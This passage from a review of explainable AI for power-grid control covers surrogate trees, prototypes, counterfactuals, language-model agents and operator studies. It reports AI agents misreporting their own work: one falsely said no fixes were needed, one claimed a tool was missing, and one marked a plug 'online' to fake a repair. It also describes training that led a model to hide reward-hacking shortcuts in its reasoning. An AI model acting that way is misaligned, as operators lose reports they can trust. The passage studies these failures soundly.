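The tree chose a different action from the agent in more than a fifth of cases, yet it kept the grid running longer. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the agent was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same situation. If so, the tree's advantage might shrink were the agent always to take its most probable action.

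Using the tree takes almost no time. Runs with the tree and runs with the agent both took about 3 milliseconds per step. Runs in which the controller never acted took slightly longer, so the simulator must account for nearly all of that time. Hickling and colleagues describe a ship-docking experiment with a similar result. A tree-based copy could explain the agent's actions in real time, while LIME and a Shapley method were too slow. Reading an explanation takes longer. The longest path through Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree has 18 tests, so an operator who spent one second on each would exceed the 15 seconds allowed for reading.

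The tree's main failure is that it may choose the same action as the original agent for a different reason. The agent relied most on how heavily the lines were loaded, especially line 11, while the tree relied most on which busbar each element was connected to. If both decided to rearrange a substation, an operator reading the tree's rule would see the position of a switch as the reason, when the agent may have acted because of the loading on line 11. Checking that the two agree on the action would not reveal this difference. The tree is therefore promising as a replacement for the agent, but it is doubtful that it explains the agent's decisions.

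*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a decision tree that copies the agent with a test that removes inputs. A disagreement between the two could reveal that the tree differs from the agent. But the agents studied run the battery of a single building, so the results are only weak evidence about supervising a grid.

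### Comparing the present with known situations

Experienced operators often choose a remedy because it worked in a similar situation, and explanations based on prototypes use the same idea. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy in Distribution Network Control*, Dobravec and Žabkar (2025) applied prototypes to a model of a real low-voltage network in Slovenia. The network has 26 customers, seven of them with solar panels, and its main problem is high voltage. Every 15 minutes, the agent tells these seven how to adjust their consumption or generation.

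The method records the agent's internal signals over many simulated days and sorts the days into three groups. The most typical day in each group becomes a prototype. A new model then compares the most recent 24 hours with each prototype and calculates its commands from the similarities. The explanation has the form "this situation is similar to prototype X, so do Y". The comparison should take very little time, and operators could study the three prototypes in advance, much as TenneT's operators study their shortlist.

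Over 20 test days, the prototype model earned an average reward of 211.5, about 5% less than the original agent's 221.8. The mean squared difference between its commands and the agent's was 3.218, although the commands range only from −1 to 1. Even if that figure is the total for all seven customers, the typical error is about 0.7 per command. Unless the study measured the error on some other scale, the model earned a similar reward by acting quite differently from the agent it was meant to copy, so its prototypes explain its own commands better than they explain the agent's.

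The groups were also poorly separated, with a score of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means completely distinct, so a day that counts as similar to prototype 2 might be almost as similar to prototype 3. Unusual days are a greater danger because the method always finds a nearest prototype, even for a fault unlike anything in the recordings. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that it does not identify rare situations that may be important. In a control room, the software would have to show how close the match is and flag when there is no good one.

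### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual explanation describes how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. The software changes the situation step by step, checks the agent's action each time, and reports the smallest change that leads to a different action. In the load-shedding case, the explanation might be "the agent would have waited if the voltage had been above 0.91 per unit". An operator can use that threshold to predict the agent's next decision, but can't do so from a share of 0.50.

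Here too, the software must test a realistic change, such as putting a capacitor back into service or reducing the load at a substation, and recalculate the power flow, because one voltage cannot rise while all its neighbours stay the same. A hundred trials at 10 milliseconds each would take a second. A larger change that the operator can make, such as connecting a capacitor, may be more useful than a smaller one outside their control, such as a cooler evening.

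The software can also keep the situation fixed and change the action. It simulates the agent's choice, no action, and the agent's second-ranked action, then shows the results side by side. In the earlier load-shedding example with a weight of 2, the display would list the voltage shortfall and the load lost for disconnecting 50 MW, 0 MW and 120 MW. An operator can judge this trade-off, and disagree with it, without knowing anything about the neural network.

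Dmitruka and Freivalds's simulations show why the comparison with no action is useful. In one scenario, the grid failed after less than two days if nobody acted, while the agent kept it running for almost 13 days. In another, the grid failed at about the same time whichever controller was used. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the agent's actions in the second scenario would have been less useful to the operator than learning that none of them helped.

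The comparison must specify what "no action" means. In these tests it meant that the agent never acts, but after an operator rejects one action, the agent may act again five minutes later. The relevant alternative is usually to do nothing now and let the agent continue.

The simulation time depends on how much is simulated. On a 36-bus grid with 59 lines, comparing three actions with all lines in service and after each single-line failure takes 3 × 60 = 180 calculations, or 1.8 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. Repeating this for every five-minute step of the next hour takes 2,160 calculations and 21.6 seconds, which is too long unless several computers share the work. The software could show the immediate results first and add the rest as they arrive.

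Power-flow calculations cannot show a fast voltage collapse or a growing oscillation. Showing these requires simulating how the grid changes over time, which takes much longer. The Karlsruhe group tried to save time by replacing the simulator with its stability-predicting network. For each of 150 test grids, the software removed one line at a time and looked for the removal that most improved the stability of the weakest bus. It rejected any removal that split the grid, lowered the minimum stability or made another bus much worse. The search took seconds per grid, while a full simulation took several hours. The predicted stability of the weakest bus rose by about 45% on average.

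Sadric and colleagues did not simulate the chosen removals, and they present the method only as a way to find candidates for proper study. The caution is necessary because a search for the highest prediction also tends to find the network's largest overestimates. An operator should not take that prediction as the expected result of an action.

Simulated consequences also don't show why the agent chose an action. An agent with a faulty sensor may pick a good action by luck, and the simulation will make the choice look sensible. The consequences matter more than the cause when an operator is deciding whether to let the action stand, but engineers who want to know whether the agent will do as well in future still need the other methods.

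### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish agents whose structure people can follow, such as decision trees and logical rules, from agents that need a separate explanation after each choice. If a network company installs a decision tree as the agent, the rule on the operator's screen is the one that produced the action. The explanation doesn't depend on a second model that could misrepresent the first, and engineers can examine every branch before the tree goes into service.

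Tests on small grids provide little evidence that opaque agents perform better than readable ones, although performance is the usual argument for using them. Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree outlasted the neural network it came from, and Thayer and Overbye's simple voltage rule did at least as well as their trained agents. A company that wants to install a neural network should therefore have to show that it beats a readable policy on the company's own grid.

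On large grids, the neural network may well pass that test. A tree with 100 endpoints can recommend at most 100 different actions, while a single substation in RTE's larger contest grids can have more than 65,000 arrangements. A tree big enough to use them would be unreadable. Dmitruka and Freivalds combined 100 larger trees, with 190,628 branching points and endpoints in total, but control did not improve. Their single tree also depends heavily on how the substations are arranged, so they expect it may fail when the same arrangement occurs with different flows. In one scenario it kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. They recommend a separate safety filter and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations.

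Readable rules can also leave out the purpose of an action. For example, a path through the tree might be a rule to change a substation's arrangement if an element is on busbar 1. An operator can confirm that the tree followed this rule, but cannot tell from it which overload the change is meant to relieve or what would happen without the change. A rational agent's plan has a goal that a programmer wrote down, but the tree only imitates a network that never had a stated goal. Even with a readable policy, the operator would need the simulated comparison with no action to decide whether to let the change stand.

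## Can agents built on language models explain grid decisions?

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can turn a request into commands for other programs and turn their output into plain English, so it seems well suited to giving operators the explanations that trained agents cannot. In some systems the language model decides what to do, and in others it only puts another agent's decision into words. Its explanations are usually easy to read, but whether they give the real reason for an action depends partly on which of these roles it has.

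### One request through GridMind

Language models sometimes invent numbers, so designers leave the calculations to established grid software. The language model plans the work, calls a power-flow or stability program, checks the result and writes the answer. Argonne's GridMind works this way. The paper *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) includes the log of a request to "solve 118", which means finding the cheapest generator setpoints that keep a 118-bus test grid within its limits.

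| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | The language model calls the optimisation program |
| 7.1 | The program has found a solution, and a separate check scores it 7.2 out of 10 |
| 33.1 | The language model has finished its answer |

Writing the answer took 26 of the 33 seconds, but the time budget above allows 10 seconds for all computing. One of the other language models tested took less than 10 seconds in total.

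The answer gave the cost and the range of voltages, and reported no broken limits. It also flagged a 374 MW gap between generation (3,868 MW) and load (4,242 MW), which no real grid could have. The automatic check did not detect this gap. The language model guessed at several causes, such as two totals that counted load differently, and advised the user to look into them.

In a second example, GridMind removed each line and transformer in turn and concluded that the grid had ample spare line capacity, because no line carried more than about 4.5% of its limit. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles explain in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) that test grids from this archive have practically unlimited line capacity unless someone changes them. GridMind's conclusion therefore matched the software's results but was meaningless. The example also contradicts Jin and colleagues'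 table of results, which gives a worst overload of 137% for the same grid and the same five critical elements. One of the six language models reported a slightly different set of lines and an overload of 165%, although all six used the same power-flow program.

The second answer ended with advice to raise generators' voltage setpoints and prepare capacitors near the weakest buses. The published version of GridMind can change loads and remove lines, but it has no commands for changing setpoints or switching capacitors, so it could not have tested this advice. But Kim, one of its developers, says in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* that "all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted, tested tools". The log supports Kim's claim about the numbers, but not about the recommendations.

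### One violation through Grid-Agent

GridMind only runs studies, while Grid-Agent (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) also chooses remedial actions and tries them on a simulated copy of the grid.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the steps Grid-Agent follows. Suppose the voltage at the far end of a distribution line is 0.93 per unit, below the limit of 0.95. One component describes the grid and lists the violation. A language model then plans a remedy, with instructions to prefer switching, then batteries, and to disconnect customers only as a last resort. It proposes closing a switch to a neighbouring line. Another component makes this change on a simulated copy of the grid and runs a power-flow calculation, which shows that the voltage rises to 0.96 but the neighbouring line is loaded to 108%. A validator rejects the plan because it causes a new violation, and restores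 the copy. The language model next proposes drawing power from a battery. This raises the voltage to 0.955 without overloading anything, so the validator accepts the plan, and a summariser writes an explanation.

An agent has to try a decision on a copy of the grid first, where it can reverse the decision without harm. On the real grid, customers would already have lost power by the time the agent reversed a bad decision to disconnect them.

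Grid-Agent removed every violation in all scenarios with four of the six language models tested, and in 63% and 44% of scenarios with the two weakest. The fastest model took less than 6 seconds on average, while two larger ones took more than 16. The grids had at most 69 buses, and the permitted actions included installing a battery at a chosen location, which operators can't do from a control room in minutes. Zhang and colleagues present the system as exploratory and have not yet compared its remedies with those of ordinary optimisation software.

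The summariser writes only after the violation is gone. In the published algorithm, its inputs are the final state of the grid and the list of actions. It can use these to describe what the battery achieved, but it has to infer why the planner chose the battery.

GridDebugAgent, a similar system, changes setpoints as a supervisory agent would. In a simulation described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), it disconnects a line, finds high voltage at two buses, lowers generator setpoints and confirms with a second calculation that no violation remains.

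Most other language-model agents for grids only run studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system at the French system operator RTE that connects language models to the company's simulation software. Experts approve the plan and review the results. Early trials on full-size models of RTE's grid worked, but Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often the agent makes mistakes. PowerDAG, a system for distribution networks, also runs only studies. According to *PowerChain to PowerDAG*, it became more reliable when software blocked invalid commands before they ran.

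### Wording a trained agent's decision

In *XRL-LLM*, the trained voltage agent described earlier chooses one of nine actions for its capacitors and tap-changers, without input from the language model. In 50 test episodes, the agent reduced the average number of buses with low voltage from 10.7 to 0.9 and cleared every violation in 58% of the episodes.

Software then calculates Shapley shares and selects the three inputs with the largest shares. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives these shares, all the voltages and the chosen action, along with background information on the network's layout, its devices and the voltage limits. It has to describe the situation, justify the action, predict its effect and tell the operator what to watch. The texts average 61 words. At four words a second, that takes about 15 seconds to read, which is all the reading time in the budget.

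*XRL-LLM* compares these texts with a plain list of the three shares and with sentences filled in from a template. GPT-4o-mini also judged the texts for 30 scenarios, scoring them from 1 to 5 without being told which method had produced each one.

| Quality | List of shares | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Usefulness for action | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
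| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| Average | 2.46 | 3.09 | 4.13 |

No operator took part, and a judge may favour text that resembles its own. A list of calculated shares contains little that could be wrong, yet it scored only 2.82 for accuracy, so the judge probably rewarded fuller explanations as well as correctness. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by checking an agent's solution with a program and leaving the written explanation out of the score, because a second language model may reward a fluent argument for an unsound decision.

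One of *XRL-LLM*'s examples contains an error that such a judge could miss. The explanation attributes a voltage of 0.928 at bus 17 to heavy load downstream, and states that the capacitor at bus 24 would give local support. In the standard version of this network, bus 17 is the last bus on the main line, so nothing is downstream of it. Bus 24 is at the end of a side branch that leaves the main line close to the substation, so a capacitor there can do little for bus 17. The voltage, the limit and the device are correct, but the connection between them is wrong. An operator who knows the network would notice the error, but one who trusts the text might wait in vain for the voltage to improve.

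In 15 scenarios under critical load, removing the background information lowered the average score from 4.23 to 2.80. The trained agent never received that information and had only voltages, device positions and what it had learned by trial and error. Much of what made the text convincing therefore described why an engineer might have chosen the action. The faithfulness test described earlier checked only the three selected inputs, not the sentences built on them.

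The wording can also vary between runs. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. *XRL-LLM* got its best scores at a temperature of 0.3. At 1.0 the average score fell to 3.52, and repeated explanations of the same action differed more in quality, so an operator who asked twice could get one good explanation and one poor one.

### Reliability in 2026

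How much an explanation matters depends on how often the agent is wrong. In a July study, Tsybina and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an agent like those in the literature. They planned 480 runs, covering six tasks, four grid sizes and two language models, with ten attempts at each combination. The agent solved only the two easiest tasks, and only on grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. The third task was to test single failures near a new load. OpenAI's model used its attempts to work out what counted as a failure and never sent one to the solver.

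On the larger grids, the supporting software failed rather than the language models. Even when the calculations were right, the agents' extra recommendations did not match the results. Tsybina and colleagues also found that most published requests to GridMind were easier than even their own easiest tasks, and that no code or data had been released for either GridMind or Grid-Agent that would let outsiders repeat the tests.

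By November the group had improved its agent considerably. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the agent on a 10,000-bus grid with four current language models. In the first experiment, the agent simulated a short circuit at one bus. In the second, it simulated short circuits at four buses in parallel. In the third, it added a 100 MW load and then simulated a short circuit at the same place. Each model did each experiment ten times. In all 120 sessions, the agent issued the right commands, matched the results of a person using the same software, and correctly reported which checks had passed.

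These experiments are strong evidence that a language-model agent can carry out a well-specified study on a large grid. They are much weaker evidence that it can choose a remedy, because the requests stated the fault, its timing and the limits to check. Simulating one fault took about 33 seconds, which is too slow for most of the urgent decisions in the time budget.

Agents that had to choose their own actions did less well. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine language models, each in charge of a home during a power cut, using real home-automation software and simulated appliances. The agents had to charge an electric car if they had warning, keep important appliances running on the car's battery, and repair the settings afterwards. Each model was tested on every combination of 15 versions of the events, three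 warning times and two sets of instructions, for a total of 810 runs.

The best agent fixed 96% of the faults and the worst fixed 4%. Some of the differences came from the instructions. When software rewrote the instructions to improve results, one of the best models left the car's battery 28% charged at the end instead of 20%, but met only 62% of the demand from important appliances, down from 84%. A network company would have to record the exact instructions along with the software version, because a change in wording can change which needs the agent puts first.

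The agents' own accounts were sometimes wrong. One model had four hours' warning of the power cut, did nothing and reported that no fixes were needed. Another reported that it had no tool for charging the car, although the tool was on its list. A home is far simpler than a grid, but a grid operator would have to rely on the same kinds of statement.

Grids are typical in this respect. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks, and finds the same gaps in all of them. The agents have no safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and human oversight is inadequate. Developers have no standard tests of trustworthiness and make little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring.

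### Why a convincing reason may not be the cause

A rational agent explains an action by looking up the goal and plan that led to it. A language model asked "why did you do that?" instead generates new text that fits the conversation so far. It has no separate record of its motive to consult. Its choice came from calculations spread over billions of weights, much as a trained agent's does, and the model may give a sensible explanation based on reasoning it didn't use to make the choice.

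Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is more likely to be the cause of the action, because it becomes part of the model's input and can influence what the model does next. But the written reasoning can be incomplete, and training can make it more so.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put training pressure directly on the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning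 shortcuts about as often as before.

The run did not involve power grids, but if engineers reward a grid agent for explanations that operators like, it may learn to write reassuring explanations without changing what it does.

Al-Refai and colleagues separate accounts that merely justify an outcome from explanations that people can test. Engineers can test these agents' explanations as they would a trained agent's, by changing the supposed reason. Suppose an agent raises the setpoint of power station A rather than B and gives A's larger reactive reserve as the reason. Engineers swap the two reserve figures and repeat the decision ten times, since the model may choose partly at random. If the agent still picks A nine times out of ten, reserve was probably not the reason. If it switches to B when B is listed first, it probably chose by list order. Twenty runs in sequence take two minutes at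 6 seconds each, so engineers would do most of this testing before the agent goes into service.

*FLARE* (2026) comes close to such a test. It studies language-model agents that reconnect customers after a fault on a distribution line, and measures regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Removing the simulator changed average regret by at most 0.007 for four of the five models. Removing the memory raised it by 0.514 for the smallest model but barely changed it for a larger model in the same family. Averages can hide changes in individual decisions, but an operator would still have good reason to doubt an explanation that one of those four models chose a switch because of the simulation.

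### Tying every sentence to a record

One proposed remedy is to allow a sentence only if software can match it to a solver result or a logged measurement. GridMind claims to do this for every number, and Picault and Goubet want every summary to be traceable to data and commands. In the earlier low-voltage case, the remedy works for only some sentences.

| Sentence in the explanation | Record to compare it with | What a match establishes |
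|---|---|---|
| The substation is at 388 kV | Time-stamped measurement | The sensor gave this reading |
| A setpoint of 408 kV will bring it to 393 kV | Power-flow result | The grid model predicts this |
| The capacitor is out for maintenance | Equipment status list | The list contains this entry |
| The agent raised the setpoint because the capacitor was out | None | Nothing about the motive |

Even facts about the grid need strict matching. Tsybina and colleagues tried to trace the numbers in AgentiGrid's reports to its log. They traced all of them for one language model and 94.1% for the weakest of the four. Most of the untraced numbers were correct but not stored in the log. In two sessions, though, the report gave the lowest voltage anywhere on the grid, 0.963 per unit, as the starting voltage of the bus under study, which was actually 1.096. The bus was at 0.937 after the new load was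 added, so a drop of 0.159 looked like a drop of 0.026. The tracing check missed the error because each number was in the log. Software can catch this mistake if it also compares the bus, the unit and the time.

The records can mislead too. In the July study, one language model left out part of a new load in half its attempts at the easiest task. It detected the omission and requested a corrected calculation, but the software treated this as a repeat of the first one and returned the old results. A sentence about the corrected calculation would have matched an entry in the log but been false. In the smart-home study, an agent could not reconnect a television plug, so it sent a message that marked the plug as "online" and then used that status as proof of the repair. An agent must therefore have no write access to the records that software uses to check it. RTE's software can also export a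 study as a separate program, which lets an engineer repeat the calculation without the language model.

None of this verifies the agent's motive, the last row of the table. The capacitor may have been out, but the agent may have raised the setpoint for some other reason. The motive can be checked only if the choice happens in a step that software records. For example, a language model could propose several remedies, and a fixed rule could pick the cheapest one that passes the security calculation. The log would then show why the rule picked that remedy over the others on the list, but not why the language model left another remedy off it.

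A rational agent's trace already contains the goal, the plans it ruled out and the condition that decided between them. If a language model were used only to put that trace into ordinary English, software could check an explanation such as "because the capacitor was out" against the entry that ruled out the capacitor plan.

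## What should operators be shown, and has it been tested with them?

Even an explanation that matches every record in the log can be useless if it reaches the operator among fifty alarms, or takes a minute to read when the operator has only thirty seconds. Designers have proposed several ways to present an agent's advice, mostly for European transmission system operators, but they have tested very few with the people who would use them. The published tests give more evidence on whether operators can use and like a tool than on whether it improves their decisions.

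### Tasks instead of alarms

Control rooms have grown by adding applications, each with its own display and alarms. The operator has to work out which alarms belong together and which problem is most urgent. Marot and colleagues think this was manageable with up to about ten applications but no longer is. In their 2020 design for an assistant at the French system operator RTE, software does the sorting and presents the operator with tasks on a single screen, an approach they call hypervision.

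A task starts from a problem, such as a line that will be overloaded. It shows how urgent the problem is, how much time remains, which recent events are related and who is already working on it. The assistant suggests actions, with the expected effect of each, and stores the operator's decision. Operators can add tasks, change their order or pass them to a colleague, so they can correct the software's priorities.

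In the design's example, an operator comes on duty at 7:00 and sees forecasts of two possible incidents. One would overload lines in area 1 around 9:00 and has three possible remedies. The other, in area 2 around 8:30, has only one remedy, which takes so long to prepare that the operator has just a couple of minutes to decide. Sorting the list by the time left to decide puts area 2 first, whereas sorting by the size of the overload might put area 1 first. The operator can leave area 1 for later, and by 8:00 a new forecast shows that the problem there has gone. Sorting tasks this way requires data on how long each remedy takes, from minutes for switching a line to hours for starting some power stations.

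Grouping alarms can also hide a new fault. If the software groups an alarm from a failing transformer under an overload it has already detected, the operator may never look at the transformer. Operators therefore need easy access to the original alarms.

Marot and colleagues also want the assistant to interrupt less and use fewer words when the operator is under pressure. When the assistant is unsure, it should give the cause, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. After an operator has acted, it should report how the grid responded, because operators rarely get this feedback and would learn from it. These are design proposals, not test results, although the software for a shared task screen exists.

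### A warning before the agent fails

Nobody can watch an agent closely for a whole shift. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) proposed that the agent should instead call the operator when it predicts it will fail. They tested this in the 2021 edition of RTE's contest, where each agent ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks. An agent could raise an alarm at any time, naming one of three areas of the grid.

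To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the operator an imaginary attention budget. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait.

An alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the grid failed. Any later and an operator would have no time to study the problem, while an earlier alarm would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. The scores published for the two best agents fit the formula

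score = 100 × [1 − (d / 25)²] × a

where d is the number of minutes by which the alarm missed the ideal time, and a is 1 if the agent named the right area and two thirds if it did not. An alarm 45 minutes before the failure has a d of 10, so it earned 84 points for the right area and 56 for a wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without failure earned 100.

The winning agent and the runner-up each completed 16 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The scores imply that only one of these nine warnings named the right area. Guessing among three areas would have got about three right.

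False alarms were frequent. The winning agent raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the 132 days it kept the grid running, and five of them were useful. Some of the others may have concerned real dangers that the agent then handled itself. Even so, an operator who responded to every alarm would soon have learned to take them less seriously.

Further experiments suggest that good warnings are harder to produce for a better agent. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They added it to an agent that never acts and to a capable one, and ran both through 24 simulated months that all ended in failure. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 months for the passive agent and 10 for the capable one. When the rule also simulated the loss of more lines, these numbers rose to 21 and 13. The capable agent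 solves the ordinary problems, so its remaining failures are hard to foresee.

No person answered these alarms. The 35 minutes and the attention budget are the organisers' assumptions about operators, and a test in a control room might well change them.

### Several options, with evidence for and against each

When there is time to choose, an assistant can show more than one action. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that the Vienna company enliteAI built on a simulated grid with 118 substations. Software monitors the grid, and when a line is about to exceed its limit, a trained agent guides a search through possible sequences of actions. The operator sees the best ones in a ranked list and can simulate how each action would affect the power flows and whether the grid would still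 be N-1 secure afterwards. No action is carried out until the operator confirms it.

The list is ready in less than three seconds, well within the 10 seconds budgeted for computing. But the accuracy of an action's simulated effect depends on the accuracy of the forecast. In a separate test, Fuxjäger and colleagues let the agent plan a day's switching and then changed the wind, either by 10% everywhere or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three quarters of the switching actions still left the lines less congested than doing nothing would have, but a small share made congestion much worse. An operator who sees one predicted line loading per action cannot tell which actions would still help if the forecast were wrong, so the list ought to mark them. The developers were considering a check for this but had not yet added one.

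Ranking has a drawback as well. People tend to rely too much on the first piece of information they see, a bias called anchoring, and a busy operator may simply take the top action. Evaluative AI, an approach that the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, tries to avoid this. Instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, the software presents several options with the evidence for and against each, and the operator does the weighing. For the low-voltage case used earlier, such a display might look like this (the numbers are invented):

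| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the power station's setpoint to 408 kV | Voltage reaches 393 kV within a minute | Uses 70 of its 120 megavars in reserve |
| Start a nearby gas turbine | Voltage reaches 395 kV and the reserve stays intact | Takes 20 minutes and costs money |
| Wait | Keeps the reserve and costs nothing | Voltage stays at 388 kV, and losing another line would take it to 371 kV |

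An operator who knows that a nearby line will soon be back in service can use this table to decide whether to wait. The message "raise the setpoint, because voltage is low" does not help with that decision.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe TenneT's GridOptions, which compares switching strategies for the next day, as an example of evaluative AI. They expect the approach to reduce both over-reliance (following bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice). That is plausible, but they offer no measurements. The software still selects the options and evidence to list, so it can mislead operators by leaving something out. Operators also have more to read. At four words a second, even the small table above takes about 16 seconds, slightly more than the time budget allows.

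### How much to show, and when

The right amount of detail depends on how far ahead the operator is looking. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators described their reasoning aloud. Close to real time, operators know what the problem is but have little time. A day ahead, they have plenty of time, but forecasts differ on where lines will be overloaded. The study proposes a different exchange for each situation.

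| Time frame | What the operator does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | Remedies with their trade-offs, from which the operator picks one |
| Same day | Fixes the parts of a plan that look right and asks for the rest again | A set of plans to carry out in stages as the forecast firms up |
| Day ahead | Picks two forecasts that differ | Plans for each forecast, and how well each works under the other |

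All three let the operator steer the search, which GridOptions does not yet allow. This could make explanations much shorter. An operator who has told the tool to search only one region and leave two substations alone does not need an explanation of why the answer excludes other regions and those substations. But these are proposals from two sessions, with a sketch of a screen, and Koster and colleagues have not reported how operators perform with it.

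The proposals belong to AI4REALNET, a larger European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, has three ways to divide work between people and AI. People can keep full control and use AI for advice, the two can decide jointly and learn from each other, or AI can run whole functions that people direct and take back when something fails. GridOptions only advises, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it in that role until it has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

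Some of the framework's suggestions for GridOptions would make operators think before they agree with a recommendation. The tool could let them enter their own remedy and compare it with the recommended ones. It could also alert them when it recommends something it has never recommended before, or prompt them to consider whether a recommendation fits what they know about the grid. These features take time to use, so they suit the evening before much better than the middle of a cascade.

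Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes operators at TenneT searching for information across many separate systems. A new tool that replaces none of these systems gives operators another screen to search, however good its explanations are.

### Liking a tool and catching its mistakes

A test with operators can measure whether they like a tool, whether they trust it, how fast they work, how often they decide correctly, and how often they notice bad advice. A tool can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, an operator may like a tool because it saves effort, trust it because it has been right for months, and then accept its advice when it is wrong.

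A good average can hide this. In an invented example, operators receive 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad. Half the operators see only the recommended action, and the others also see a persuasive reason for it.

| | Action only | Action with a persuasive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Bad advice rejected | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct responses | 87 | 91 |

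Operators who saw the explanation gave more correct responses and were probably faster and more trusting. But they let seven bad actions through, compared with four without the explanation. If letting a bad action through does ten times as much harm as needlessly rejecting a good one, the total harm rises from 49 units to 72.

An explanation can have this effect because it directs attention to the facts that support the action. In the earlier case of a sensor stuck at 388 kilovolts, an operator who sees only a raised setpoint might look up the voltage at a neighbouring substation, but one who reads "raised because the substation is at 388 kilovolts" may see no need to. An explanation can also expose a mistake, as with the capacitor whose status nobody had updated. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the operator knows and how much time they have to check, and only a test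 that includes bad advice can settle it.

### GridOptions and all its users

The most complete test of a tool in actual use comes from TenneT. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) individually studied, in the control room, all eight senior operators who use GridOptions.

Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust, then worked through 11 small steps, such as opening a table or finding an overloaded line. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each step alone, needed help or failed. Four operators made no mistakes. Two asked a question only at the end, about the drawings that show the switches in a substation, and the other two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a step, and the average score was 90 out of 100.

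Three of the eight took part in a second session. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first session and one who had done less well. These three carried out a few broader tasks in their own way and rated the tool with two standard questionnaires. The usability score was 91.7 out of 100, and the workload score was 0, the lowest possible. All three worked almost exactly as the designers had intended.

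These results show that operators can navigate GridOptions and that it doesn't burden them on a calm day. The score of 90 does not measure the quality of their decisions, because the researchers had defined the correct step in advance and the operators only had to find it. The usability and workload results come from three people, two of them picked for their skill. The lead researcher also led the development of the tool, and operators may be reluctant to criticize a colleague's work.

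Trust was lower, at 69.2. The questionnaire asked about AI tools in general as well as this one, and the operators had little experience with either. They were neutral about relying on AI and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. A moderate score is not a defect in itself, because the first version of GridOptions leaves out voltage and trusting it completely would be a mistake.

None of the cases contained poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, so the study cannot show whether comparing options protects against over-reliance. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, in which they look at a drawing of the exact switches to be operated, because they already knew them. Skipping this step saves time when the strategy is familiar, but it deserves a follow-up because the drawing would give operators their best chance of noticing if the tool's model of a substation were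 out of date.

### One engineer and a neural-network adviser

American researchers have tested how advice affects performance, but on a very small scale. The national laboratory PNNL developed ACAT, which uses a neural network to recommend remedies when contingency analysis finds that the loss of a line or transformer would break a limit. ACAT lists these remedies as text on a large monitor.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), the fuller of two accounts of the test, describes a single participant who solved seven problems, each with and without ACAT, on a simulated 118-bus grid in a replica control room. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) add in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* that he was a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several power companies and knew real-time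 control-room operation. He had an operations manual throughout and could ignore the advice.

The table leaves out one easy problem that the engineer solved from memory. The action penalty measures how much he changed on the grid, so lower is better.

| Problem | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Penalty without ACAT | Penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
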